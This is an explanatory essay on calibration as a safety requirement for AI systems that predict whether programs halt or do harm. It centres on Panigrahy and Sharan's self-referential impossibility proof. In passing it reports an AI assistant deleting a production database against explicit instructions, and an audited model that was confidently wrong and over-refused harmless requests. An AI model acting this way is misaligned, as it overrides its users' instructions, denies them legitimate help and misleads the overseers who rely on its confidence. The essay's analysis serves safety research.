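# Calibration as a safety requirement for AI systems that predict programs and themselves

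## What it means for a probability claim to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it claims match how often the events occur. Meteorologists have judged rain forecasts by this standard for decades, and AI researchers now apply it to systems that predict what a computer program will do, or what they themselves will do. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) made calibration a formal requirement for an AI system that predicts whether programs finish running. They proved that a system that meets this requirement and always finishes running must decline to answer about some program that finishes at least 99% of the time. Whether that is a serious loss, and how much safety the requirement brings, depends on what a claimed probability has to match.

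Suppose an AI system reviews programs before a company runs them, and it gives one program a 90% probability of finishing without deleting a file. The company runs the program, and it finishes without deleting any. This outcome does not show that the 90% was right, because it is also consistent with 60% or 99%, and a deleted file would not have shown that the 90% was wrong. A single outcome can refute only a claim of 0% or 100%. Any probability in between has to be compared with a frequency, measured either across the many programs for which the system gave the same figure or across many runs of this one program.

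### Calibration on average

The older definition of calibration applies to many claims taken together. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid (1982) considers all the days on which a forecaster put the chance of rain close to some value, say 30%, and asks what proportion of those days had rain in the long run. Plotting this proportion against the stated probability, for every value the forecaster uses, gives a calibration curve. The forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal.

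Suppose the program reviewer gives each of one hundred programs a 90% chance of finishing without deleting a file, and each of another hundred a 70% chance. If about 90 of the first hundred and about 70 of the second do so, the reviewer is calibrated on average. Chance alone would often move the first count by about three in either direction. If only 75 of the first hundred finish without deleting a file, the reviewer is overconfident at the 90% level. Dawid reports a common suggestion that users correct such forecasts themselves by reading every "90%" as 75%.

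This definition does not refer to the true probability of rain on a particular day. Dawid saw this as an advantage, because finding a true probability would require identifying days that were alike in all relevant respects, and he doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those were.

### Calibration on each input

Pooling predictions can hide large errors. Suppose eighty of the hundred programs that received 90% are certain to finish without deleting a file, and the other twenty each have a 50% chance of doing so. On average, 80 + 10 = 90 of the hundred will finish without a deletion, so the 90% predictions are calibrated. But 90% is 10 points too low for each of the eighty and 40 points too high for each of the twenty.

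Calibration on each input requires the claimed probability to match the frequency for that particular program. Panigrahy and Sharan require this for every program and every input, within a tolerance of 0.25, so the system above would pass on the eighty harmless programs and fail on the coin-tossers.

The difference matters most when somebody chooses the inputs. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, describe a bank whose credit forecasts are right on average but overstate the risk of one group of customers and understate that of another. The group whose risk is understated can exploit the mistake, and once its members make up more of the applicants, the forecasts are no longer right on average. Similarly, someone who wanted to get a destructive program past the reviewer would submit only coin-tossing programs. The company would see a forecast of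 90% each time but lose a file in half the runs.

Some standards fall between these extremes. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where wet and dry days alternate and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Half the days are wet, so his forecasts are right on average, but it rains on every odd-numbered day and he still announces 50% for those. Dawid's stricter test compares forecasts with outcomes on days selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass for every such rule, their probabilities must be nearly identical in the long run. Group frequencies can therefore nearly determine the probability for a single case, but only relative to a given body of information. A forecaster who knew more could pass the corresponding tests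 with different probabilities.

### Accuracy and informativeness

A forecaster can be calibrated and still provide almost no information. Dawid noted in 1982 that someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency of rain, the base rate, is well calibrated but not a good forecaster. The table below gives an invented example in which four systems review the same hundred programs. Sixty of the programs are safe (they finish and delete nothing) and forty are not. For the third column, a claim above 50% counts as "safe" and a claim below 50% counts as "unsafe".

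| System | Claimed probability of "safe" | Correct verdicts | Calibrated on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all 100 programs | 60 | Yes |
| B | 90% for 50 programs, 45 of them safe; 30% for the other 50, 15 of them safe | 80 | Yes |
| C | 100% for the 60 safe programs, 0% for the 40 unsafe | 100 | Yes |
| D | 99% for the 60 safe programs, 45% for the 40 unsafe | 100 | No |

System A gives every program the base rate, so it doesn't help the company choose between them. System D never ranks an unsafe program above a safe one, but its figure of 45% is badly off, since none of the programs that received it were safe. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration separately from discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates successes from failures. D does this perfectly and A does not do it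 at all.

System A does much worse when calibration is measured on each input. If each of the hundred programs behaves the same way every time, its forecast of 60% is 40 points too low for the safe programs and 60 points too high for the rest. Base-rate forecasting counts as calibrated only when errors are allowed to cancel across programs.

### Where the probability comes from

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step on some input. Some programs make random choices. For example, a program might draw a whole number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely, and delete a file if the number is 10. The 90% chance that it doesn't delete the file is a fact about the program. A reader can work it out from the instructions, or run the program 1,000 times and get an estimate that is probably within two percentage points.

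Anyone can restart a program from the same state as often as they like, but most forecasters can't repeat the event they predict. Next Tuesday's weather, for example, happens only once. Zhao and colleagues studied a setting in which no input appears twice. They proved that, for forecasts of a continuous quantity, no test on a finite dataset can verify calibration on each input if the forecaster makes no random choices.

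A deterministic program makes no random choices, so every run on the same input gives the same result, and the frequency of any result is either 0 or 1. Such a program might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. Mathematics already determines whether it will stop, though perhaps nobody knows the answer. A claim of 90% then describes the predictor's information rather than any chance in the program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about reasoning agents, calls uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs *logical uncertainty*.

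Standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about the output of a computation, even one that would take too long to run, because a fully coherent set of probabilities assigns 1 to every theorem (*Inductive Coherence*, 2016). In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues studied a weaker kind of reasoner that revises its probabilities day by day. Given a regular sequence of programs that all halt, it learns to assign each a high probability of halting. If the programs run forever, it may never become certain that they do, but it learns not to expect them to stop soon. Reasonable beliefs about fixed programs are therefore possible, and they can match a frequency across many programs. Calibration on each input instead compares each claim with 0 or 1, so a claim of 50% fails under any tolerance smaller than one half.

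The behaviour of AI agents also involves chance. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, typically produces text by drawing each next piece at random from weighted options. An agent that uses such a model to operate software may therefore delete a file in one attempt at a task and leave it alone in the next. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record the share of successes. They also mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. No one can tell from one such incident whether the same request would end badly one time in two or one time in ten thousand.

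An agent's success rate on a task also depends on the circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues also reword the instructions and reorder the data that the agent's tools return, because changes that should be harmless can turn success into failure. A claim that an agent has a 90% chance of success is therefore definite only if it specifies the task, the tools and the wording of the instructions.

### Halting and abstaining

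A program halts when it finishes running. A loop that repeats earlier steps can keep it running forever, so "will finish without deleting a file" includes a claim about halting. Running the program does not always show whether it halts, because a program still running after a week may stop in the next minute. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, points out that no finite run can show that a program never stops.

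Alan Turing proved, in a paper published in 1937, that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program and every input whether the program halts. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and does the opposite of the result. If the result is "halts", the program loops forever, and if it is "does not halt", the program stops at once. Either result is false, so no such algorithm exists. The same limit applies to detecting whether a program deletes a file. If a line that deletes a file is added to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the file is deleted exactly when the original program halts, so a perfect detector of deletions would also be a perfect detector of halting.

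Turing's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts, but it allows methods that are right about most of the programs people write. Software engineers have long had verification tools that prove termination in many cases, and *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests language models on the same kind of question.

A predictor can also abstain by answering "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan begin with strictly accurate systems, which may abstain any number of times but never give a false answer. Calibration relaxes this by allowing events given a 90% probability to fail to occur about one time in ten. Neither standard penalises abstention, so a system that answered "don't know" to every question would satisfy both and be useless. Any such requirement therefore has to be paired with some expectation about how often the system answers.

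### Why safety researchers wanted calibration

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made a practical case for calibration in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for machine learning. They argued that human monitors need to know when to rely on a deployed system and when to override it. Monitors who cannot tell may defer too readily and give up too much control. Models at the time were often overconfident, and the agenda proposed work on calibration so that monitors could weigh a model's outputs properly.

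Suppose a lost file costs a company $1,000, and an engineer charges $50 to read a program and catch any deletion. Hiring the engineer is worth the money when the chance of a loss exceeds 5%. If the system predicts a 3% chance for programs that delete a file 10% of the time, the company skips the reading and loses an average of $100 per program, twice the engineer's fee. Ranking the programs perfectly from safest to riskiest would not prevent this, because the company needs accurate probabilities to know which programs exceed the 5% threshold.

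Researchers have extended the argument to newer systems. Rabanser and colleagues want an agent's stated confidence to help users decide whether to act on a result, verify it or defer. Oversight of advanced AI still ultimately depends on human judgement, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), while the outputs people must judge grow longer and more complex.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) is an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's confidence scores were saturated, so an application built on it could not use a score threshold to decide when to withhold an answer. Users could not identify the errors by inspection either, because the model's confident right and wrong answers were statistically equivalent across fifteen features visible to them. The audit also found that the model abstained too rarely on questions with false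 premises and refused too many harmless requests. If the program reviewer reports 97% when it should say "don't know", the company avoids paying an engineer $50 but can lose the file.

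## The definition of a calibration-safe system

Panigrahy and Sharan consider an AI system that receives a program and an input and replies "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". The system may make random choices, as a language model does, so it can give different replies to the same question. The program may make random choices too. Their definition compares how often the system gives an answer with how often that answer is true.

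### The two clauses

Take one program and one input. Let h be the probability that the program halts on that input. Let p be the probability that the system replies "halts" when someone asks about it, and r the probability that the system replies "does not halt". Definition 4.1 in the September 2025 version of the paper calls a system calibration-safe if it meets two conditions for every program and every input:

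1. If p is greater than 0, then h lies between p − 0.25 and p + 0.25.
2. If r is greater than 0, then 1 − h, the probability that the program does not halt, lies between r − 0.25 and r + 0.25.

Suppose a program picks a random whole number from 1 to 10, stops if the number is 6 or less, and otherwise loops forever. Its probability of halting, h, is 0.6. A system that replies "halts" 60% of the time and "does not halt" 40% of the time matches the program. The tolerance also allows "halts" anywhere from 35% to 85% of the time, and "does not halt" anywhere from 15% to 65%. A system that always replies "halts" violates the first clause, because p is then 1 and h would have to be at least 0.75.

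A system that always replies "don't know" is exempt from both clauses, because p and r are then both 0. It loses this exemption if it gives an answer with any positive probability. For example, if a program always halts, a system that says "halts" once in a million replies and otherwise abstains does not comply, because h is 1 and p is almost 0.

The clauses reduce to one rule for deterministic programs, where h is either 0 or 1. If a calibration-safe system ever gives the true answer about such a program, it must do so at least 75% of the time. It may give the false answer up to 25% of the time.

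A system can comply on many programs by imitating them. It could run the program once with fresh random choices, stop after an hour, and reply "halts" if the program has halted and "don't know" if it hasn't. This system replies "halts" 60% of the time for the program that halts in 60% of runs, if those runs take a few seconds. It always abstains on a program that never halts. It fails on a program that halts within an hour in 20% of runs and after a year in the rest, because p is then 0.2 while h is 1.

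### Answer frequencies and stated numbers

The probability p is the frequency with which the system gives a reply, and the system never outputs p itself. The published paper's introduction is easy to misread on this point because it describes a system that outputs that a program "terminates with probability p". The formal clauses concern a system that outputs "halts" with probability p. The proof confirms this reading because its central program repeatedly queries the system with the same question and uses the replies to estimate whether p is above one half.

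Someone who asks only once therefore can't tell whether p is 0.4 or 1, and has to repeat the question to find out. According to *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) flips are always enough to estimate a coin's unknown chance of heads to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same formula applies to a system's replies if each one is an independent draw. Asking 43 times is then enough to find p to within 0.25 with 99% confidence.

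A more familiar requirement would apply to a system that answers with a number such as "60%", much as a weather forecaster does, or with "don't know". The system complies if, whenever it states a number for a program and input, the program's probability of halting on that input is within 0.25 of that number. If it states different numbers on different occasions, each must meet this condition. Panigrahy and Sharan do not define this stated-number variant.

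A deterministic system always gives the same reply to the same question, so p and r can only be 0 or 1. The formal definition therefore requires it to abstain on every program that halts more than 25% but less than 75% of the time, even if it has worked out the exact chance. The stated-number variant allows it to reply with that chance, such as "60%".

Each stated number must pass separately because a weaker standard can be trivial to meet. Zhao and colleagues studied a weaker standard for forecasters that make random choices, in which those choices count towards the match between forecasts and outcomes. For most prediction tasks, some randomised forecaster is then trivially calibrated on each input. They concluded that a useful forecaster must also meet a separate objective, sharpness, which favours precise forecasts over vague ones.

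Li and colleagues had already combined a stated value with the option to abstain. Their learner must either predict a value to within a fixed error or say "I don't know". A single bad prediction makes the whole run a failure, which may happen only with a small probability. Unlike Panigrahy and Sharan, they also limit how often the learner may abstain. In one of their examples, one patron of a bar starts fights, another prevents them, and the learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. Each time it says "I don't know", it sees what happens and rules out at least one possible pair of instigator and peacemaker. With ten patrons there are 90 such pairs, so it abstains at most 90 times. The learner can do this because it knows from the start what kind of rule governs the fights, whereas a system that answers questions about arbitrary programs has no such list of possibilities.

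The formal definition and the stated-number variant can give opposite results for current language models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a coin flip 200 times replied heads about 85% of the time. Suppose a model had the same bias when asked about a program that flips a fair coin and halts on heads. It would reply "halts" 85% of the time, 35 points more often than the program actually halts, and so fail the formal definition. The same model might well state "50%" if asked for a number, which would pass the stated-number variant.

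As in the coin result, models in several studies reviewed by *Sample What You Say* (2026) described a distribution correctly but did not sample from it. The paper also cites work showing that aligned models, which have had further training to make them helpful and well-mannered, generate random numbers less well than the base models they came from. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes a test that tells a model to output a 1 with a given probability, 100 times for each of 101 probabilities, and cautions that phrasing the same probability differently may change the results. A system could therefore be calibration-safe under one wording of "does this program halt?" but not under another.

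Researchers disagree about whether the confidence a model states in words is more reliable than probabilities derived from sampling its answers. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better. The 2026 paper adds that the result can depend on how researchers measure the two, even when the answers stay the same. Evidence that a model states good probabilities is therefore weak evidence that it is calibration-safe in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense.

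### Strict accuracy and the change of name

The paper's main results concern strictly accurate systems, which never give a false answer. The published version adds that if a system makes random choices, every answer it gives with non-zero probability must be correct. A system that gives one false reply in a million therefore violates strict accuracy.

Strict accuracy needs a more careful definition when the program makes random choices, because the program may halt on one run and not on the next. In an appendix, Panigrahy and Sharan allow three answers: the program always halts, it halts for some random choices but not for others, or it never halts. A strictly accurate system would give the middle answer both for a program that halts 60% of the time and for one that halts 1% of the time. A calibrated system's replies can reflect the difference.

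In the September 2025 version of their paper, Panigrahy and Sharan called a strictly accurate system "safe" and a system that met the two clauses "calibration-safe". They changed these terms to "accurate" and "calibrated" in the version published at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC). "Calibration safe" still appears in the published proof, where two of the three cases conclude that the system is "not calibration safe" and the third that it is "not calibrated".

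"Accurate" is the better word for a system that makes no false claims. A system could truthfully report that a program will erase a hard disk and then run it anyway, and few people would call that safe. The published text links accuracy to factuality and reliability, and to safety only in some situations. Changing "calibration-safe" to "calibrated" is less helpful, because most researchers use "calibrated" to mean agreement on average.

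### Neither requirement implies the other

Panigrahy and Sharan describe calibration as a relaxation of accuracy, but under their definitions a strictly accurate system is not necessarily calibration-safe. The table below applies both requirements to six cases. An answer of "halts" counts as true only if the program halts in every run, and "does not halt" only if it never halts. Where the percentages do not add up to 100%, the system replies "don't know" the rest of the time. Each verdict covers only the program in that row, but a calibration-safe system has to comply on every program.

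| Program | System's replies | Meets the calibration clauses | Strictly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts in 60% of runs | "halts" 60%, "does not halt" 40% | Yes | No |
| Halts in 60% of runs | "halts" 100% | No, since 0.6 is below 0.75 | No |
| Any program | "don't know" 100% | Yes, since neither clause applies | Yes |
| Never halts | "halts" 20% | Yes, since 0 is within 0.25 of 0.2 | No |
| Always halts | "halts" 50% | No, since 1 is more than 0.25 above 0.5 | Yes |
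| Always halts | "halts" 100% | Yes | Yes |

If a program never halts and a system says "halts" in 20% of its replies and abstains in the rest, every claim it makes is false. The system still meets the calibration clauses, because 20% is close enough to 0%. If the program always halts and a system says "halts" in half of its replies and abstains in the rest, it makes only true claims but fails the clauses, because 50% is too far from 100%. A user who wanted to avoid false claims would prefer the replies that fail the calibration test.

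These results follow from the definitions, although Panigrahy and Sharan do not discuss them. The results arise because the clauses let partial abstention lower p. Each "don't know" counts as if the system had claimed a lower chance of halting, even though it may only have been cautious.

For deterministic systems, which either always answer a given question or always abstain on it, calibration is a weaker requirement than strict accuracy. If such a system outputs "halts", strict accuracy requires the program to halt every time, while calibration requires it to halt at least 75% of the time. Every strictly accurate deterministic system is therefore calibration-safe. A strictly accurate system can fail to be calibration-safe only if it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on the same question.

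Measuring p only over the replies that give an answer, instead of over all replies, would restore the definition's implication for all systems. The system that says "halts" half the time about a program that always halts would then have a p of 1 and pass. The system that says "halts" a fifth of the time about a program that never halts would also have a p of 1, but it would fail. The stated-number variant gives the same results if "halts" becomes "100%" and "does not halt" becomes "0%".

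As the definitions stand, a theorem about calibration-safe systems does not automatically apply to strictly accurate ones. Panigrahy and Sharan prove their impossibility results separately for each kind of system.

### Rare harms and the tolerance of 0.25

A loose tolerance suits an impossibility proof because any limit that applies to every system calibrated to within 0.25 also applies to those calibrated to within 0.01. But a tolerance of 0.25 is far too loose for a company that wants to use calibration to protect against a serious but rare harm.

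Panigrahy and Sharan define calibration only for halting, but elsewhere in the paper they call a program "harmless" if it never enters a state listed in advance as harmful. The two clauses of the calibration definition are easy to adapt by replacing "halts" with "harmless" and "does not halt" with "harmful", and measuring probabilities over runs of the program.

Suppose a program works properly in 80% of its runs and wipes a customer database in the other 20%. A system that always replies "harmless" has a p of 1, which is within 0.25 of the true figure of 0.8, so the system complies. If a company relies on that reply and runs the program once a day for five days, its chance of never losing the database is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The stated-number variant offers no more protection, since it would allow the system to put the chance of harm at 0%.

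The system could reply "harmless" about every program and still comply, as long as none of them does harm in more than 25% of runs. Its replies then wouldn't distinguish a program that never touches the database from one that wipes it in 20% of runs. A figure that may be off by 25 percentage points also can't show whether a program exceeds the 5% threshold for hiring an engineer in the earlier example.

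A smaller tolerance would help, but it would take many more runs. With a tolerance of 0.01, a system could no longer reply "harmless" every time about the program that wipes the database in 20% of runs. It could still do so about a program that wipes the database once in a hundred runs, which is too often for a program that runs every day. By Li and colleagues' formula, about 26,500 runs are enough to estimate a program's chance of harm to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, compared with 43 for a tolerance of 0.25.

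The tolerance for rare harms would make more sense as a ratio. A rule might require the stated chance of harm to be between half and twice the true chance. A system then couldn't report 0% for any harm that sometimes occurs, and it would have to give different numbers for a program that wipes the database once in a hundred runs and one that does so once in ten thousand.

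## A program that a calibration-safe system cannot say halts

Panigrahy and Sharan's proof uses a program that runs the AI system on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the system predicts. If the system predicts that the program will halt, the program loops forever. Turing's theorem on halting uses the same trick. A system that may abstain can avoid the contradiction by replying "don't know", but the program then halts without the system having predicted it.

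### The deterministic version

The simplest case is a deterministic system that always finishes running. Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the first version of their paper, lists a program for this case that they name after the logician Kurt Gödel. It has three steps:

1. Run the system on the text of this program.
2. If the reply is "well-behaved", loop forever.
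3. If the reply is anything else, stop.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene makes Step 1 possible. In any general-purpose programming language, a programmer can write a program that reconstructs its own text and passes it to another procedure. The program here takes no input, so "well-behaved" means that it halts.

If the system replies "well-behaved", the program loops, so the reply is false. If it replies "not well-behaved", the program halts, so that reply is false too. If it replies "don't know", the program also halts, but the system has made no claim. A strictly accurate system must therefore reply "don't know". A person who knows that the system is strictly accurate can work out in a few lines that the program halts, but the system can't give that answer.

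The same argument applies to a deterministic calibration-safe system, since with either answer it would always be claiming something that never happens.

A system that makes random choices can avoid this problem. The program above runs the system only once, so if the system replies "halts" with probability p, the program halts with probability 1 − p. A system that replies "halts" or "does not halt" with equal probability is then exactly right, because the program halts in half its runs. To rule this out, the program's behavior must depend on how often the system replies "halts", which can't be determined from a single reply.

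### Comparing the system with a coin

For randomised systems, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that compares the system with a fair coin:

1. Let arm 1 be a toss of a fair coin, which scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
2. Let arm 2 be a fresh run of the system on the text of this program, which scores 1 if the reply is "halts" and 0 if it is anything else.
3. Use a best-arm identification procedure, with an error probability of 0.01, to decide which arm has the higher average score.
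4. If arm 2 has the higher average, loop forever. If arm 1 has, stop.

The word "arm" comes from slot machines. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about each one only by pulling its arm. Best-arm identification is the task of finding the machine with the highest average. In the fixed-confidence setting, the gambler chooses an acceptable chance of error in advance and keeps pulling until the evidence is strong enough. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) mentions successive elimination as an earlier method for this setting. The method pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops any that are clearly worse than another.

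In a simple version with two arms and an error probability of 0.01, each arm's range after n pulls of each arm is its average score plus or minus √(ln(700n²)/(2n)). The procedure stops when the two ranges no longer overlap, and picks the arm with the higher range. The ranges shrink slowly enough that the chance of either one ever missing its arm's true average is below 1%.

This version needs about 220 pulls of each arm if the system replies "halts" 90% of the time, but about 670,000 if it replies "halts" 51% of the time, because the system is then much harder to tell apart from the coin. Panigrahy and Sharan use a procedure that needs fewer pulls, but the number still grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the arms.

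The procedure can't have a fixed limit on the number of pulls, because the program's chance of halting would then fall gradually from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as p rose past one half, and at some point it would equal p. Without a limit, the chance drops abruptly at one half.

### The four cases

As before, p is the probability that the system replies "halts" about this program, and h is the probability that the program halts. The value of p is fixed, even if nobody knows it. The table covers the possibilities.

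| p | What the program does | h | Gap between p and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Picks arm 2 and loops in at least 99% of runs | At most 0.01 | More than 0.49 |
| Exactly 0.5 | Never finishes the comparison in at least 90% of runs | At most 0.1 | At least 0.4 |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | Picks arm 1 and stops in at least 99% of runs | At least 0.99 | More than 0.49 |
| 0 | Picks arm 1 and stops in at least 99% of runs | At least 0.99 | The clause about "halts" does not apply |

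For example, if the system replies "halts" 80% of the time, the program halts at most 1% of the time. If the system replies "halts" only 30% of the time, the program halts at least 99% of the time. In both cases the two rates differ by far more than 0.25.

The case where p is exactly 0.5 needs a separate argument, because the procedure's guarantee does not cover ties between the arms. Suppose the procedure stopped within some fixed number of steps more than 10% of the time. It would then pick one of the arms, say arm 2, more than 5% of the time. If p were very slightly below 0.5 instead, the replies over those steps would look almost the same, so the procedure would still pick arm 2 more than 4% of the time. But arm 2 would then be the worse arm, and the guarantee allows that mistake at most 1% of the time. So with a tie the procedure stops in at most 10% of runs, and in the rest the program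 tosses coins and runs the system forever.

Any positive p therefore violates the clause about "halts". If a calibration-safe system always finishes running, its p must be 0, and the program then halts at least 99% of the time.

### What the proof establishes

In their theorem, Panigrahy and Sharan make the stronger claim that the system abstains on the program with probability 1. In the proof, they infer directly from p being 0 that the system always replies "don't know". But a system can also reply "does not halt", which the program treats the same as "don't know".

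Suppose the system replies "does not halt" 20% of the time and "don't know" 80% of the time. The program fails to halt at most 1% of the time. That is within 25 percentage points of 20%, so the system meets the clause about "does not halt". The definition allows this false reply up to about a quarter of the time.

Choosing a different program would not repair the theorem. Consider a system that tosses a coin until it lands heads and calls the number of tosses N. It then computes the exact chance that the submitted program halts within N steps by checking every possible result of the program's own coin tosses. If that chance is above 75%, the system replies "does not halt" one time in five. In all other cases it replies "don't know".

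This perverse system finishes running unless the coin lands tails forever, which has probability 0. It is also calibration-safe, because it replies "does not halt" only about programs whose chance of not halting is below 25%, and it gives that reply at most 20% of the time. Yet for every program that halts more than 75% of the time, N is sometimes large enough for the system to answer. So the system does not always abstain on any program that halts at least 99% of the time.

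The proof does show that the system never replies "halts" about a program that almost always halts. This is enough for Panigrahy and Sharan's main point, because "halts" is the correct answer and the system can't give it. The stronger claim is also true for deterministic systems, since such a system would have to reply "does not halt" either every time or never.

The case where p lies between 0 and 0.5 depends on each "don't know" lowering p. If p were calculated only from replies that give an answer, a system that replied "halts" 20% of the time and abstained otherwise would comply. Under that rule, if the perverse system replied "halts" whenever it now considers replying "does not halt", it would be calibrated and would sometimes answer correctly about the self-referential program. The theorem therefore relies on a rule that penalises a randomised system for answering correctly only some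 of the time.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove their theorem for a tolerance of 0.25, but the same program works for any tolerance below 0.4, the smallest gap in the table. Only the tie produces a gap that small, and a smaller error probability widens it. With an error probability of 0.001, the tie argument gives an h of at most 0.01 and a gap of at least 0.49. A small enough error probability extends the result to any tolerance below 0.5. The argument cannot work at 0.5, because a system that replied "halts" half the time and abstained otherwise would be within tolerance on every program.

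### Why the system must always finish running

The program can stop only after the system has replied. If the system may run forever, the program may get stuck on its first pull of arm 2.

For example, a system might run the submitted program and reply "halts" once the program stops. This system never makes a false claim about a deterministic program. When it runs the self-referential program, that program starts a second copy of the system, which starts a second copy of the program, and so on. No copy ever replies, and the original program doesn't halt, so "halts" would have been the wrong reply.

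Panigrahy and Sharan note that a time limit on the system removes the problem. If the system has no answer when the limit runs out, it replies "don't know" and stops. Most deployed systems already have such limits, so the requirement is mild.

For strictly accurate systems, Panigrahy and Sharan also have a proof that does not need the requirement. Their program takes as input a program and a trace, a step-by-step record of the system being run on that program. Instead of running the system, it checks that the system could have taken each step in the trace, which always takes a finite time. If they all pass and the trace ends in "well-behaved", it runs the input program on this same pair and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops.

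If the system is strictly accurate, any program it calls well-behaved in a valid trace does halt, so the checking program always halts too. Suppose the system called the checking program itself well-behaved in some valid trace. Given its own text and that trace, the checking program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible, so no such trace exists. This method doesn't carry over directly to calibration, because one trace shows a single reply, not how often the system gives it.

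### How trust supplies the missing answer

A person can prove that the program halts at least 99% of the time by working through the four cases, but the proof must assume that the system is calibration-safe. Panigrahy and Sharan call this assumption trust. A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it meets its requirement, based on a mathematical proof, tests, or both. In the 2025 version of their paper, they call the assumption "calibration-trust" when the requirement is calibration.

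The assumption can be wrong. If the system actually replies "halts" 80% of the time, people who trust it will conclude that the program almost always halts, when it almost always loops. They would be reasoning validly from a false premise. They can be no surer that the program halts than they are that the system is calibrated.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. Someone who trusts a calibration-safe system can prove that the program halts at least 99% of the time, but the system never replies "halts". They conclude that a well-behaved system can't be calibrated, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. This standard is very demanding, because a system that solved every open problem in mathematics would still fail to meet it if it couldn't say that this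 one program halts.

### Programs that do harm

People who review programs usually care more about damage than halting. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their result for strictly accurate systems to programs that may enter harmful states, such as wiping a database. Their program runs the system on the program's own text. If the system replies "harmless", the program does something harmful. Otherwise it stops without doing harm. A strictly accurate system can't reply "harmless", so the program never does harm, and people who trust the system can prove this.

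This requires the system to always finish running and to do no harm while it runs. Otherwise, the program could do harm just by consulting the system.

The same argument works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program written to test for prime numbers gives correct answers. It does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any such property of behaviour for every program. Panigrahy and Sharan's version lets the system abstain and adds the assumption that it is trusted.

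They state this extension only for strict accuracy, but the coin comparison seems to carry over to calibration. Suppose the program wipes the database if the system replies "harmless" more often than the coin lands heads, and otherwise stops. When p is above 0.5, the program does harm at least 99% of the time. When p is between 0 and 0.5, it is harmless at least 99% of the time. When p is exactly 0.5, it is harmless at least 90% of the time, because it usually never finishes the comparison. In each case, the probability that the program is harmless differs from p by at least 0.4, so a calibration-safe system could never reply "harmless".

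A company that runs only the programs its reviewer calls harmless never gets to run this one program, which is harmless. If the reviewer were not calibration-safe and usually called the program harmless, the company would lose its database.

### How much one program matters

A single program is weak evidence about the programs people actually write. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result covers the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They compare it to Gödel's and Turing's theorems, which also concern worst cases but still mark the limits of what is possible.

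An earlier argument by Alfonseca and colleagues met the same objection. They used computability theory to argue that no one can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI system will never do anything unsafe. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that this does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

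*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives some idea of how rare such obstructions are. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that about 1.6% would at some point perform a forbidden operation. A test that ran each program for only 8 steps missed 30% of the longest unsafe programs, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none of any length. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour he could not settle. He concludes that the obstruction is adversarial, not typical.

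His experiment tested time-limited safety checks, not calibration, and his random programs had no instruction for consulting the checker. Their instructions were also drawn uniformly at random, unlike those in programs that people write. The figures therefore suggest that hard cases seldom arise by chance, but they don't measure how often somebody would write one on purpose. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that programs that ask a general-purpose AI system about themselves may not be implausible. An agent that writes code and asks the same model to review it already comes close, although its code would also have to act against the review.

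Real programs also run under time limits, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. Even so, Panigrahy and Sharan show that if a strictly accurate system always finishes within T steps, there is a program that always halts a few steps after T, and the system can never say that it halts. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that never abstains and is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as running the program for the whole time limit.

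### Asking a different system

The program defeats only the system it calls. A second system could correctly output "halts" for the program if the first system is calibration-safe. A new version of the first system could also learn the answer. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the new version has the same problem, because an adversary can write a new program that calls it.

This reply is correct, but a company may not need one system that answers every question. If it has two separate reviewers, each can review the programs that run the other. The difficulty returns if a program can run both. The company's procedure for combining their answers is then itself a system, and the theorem applies to it as long as it always finishes running.

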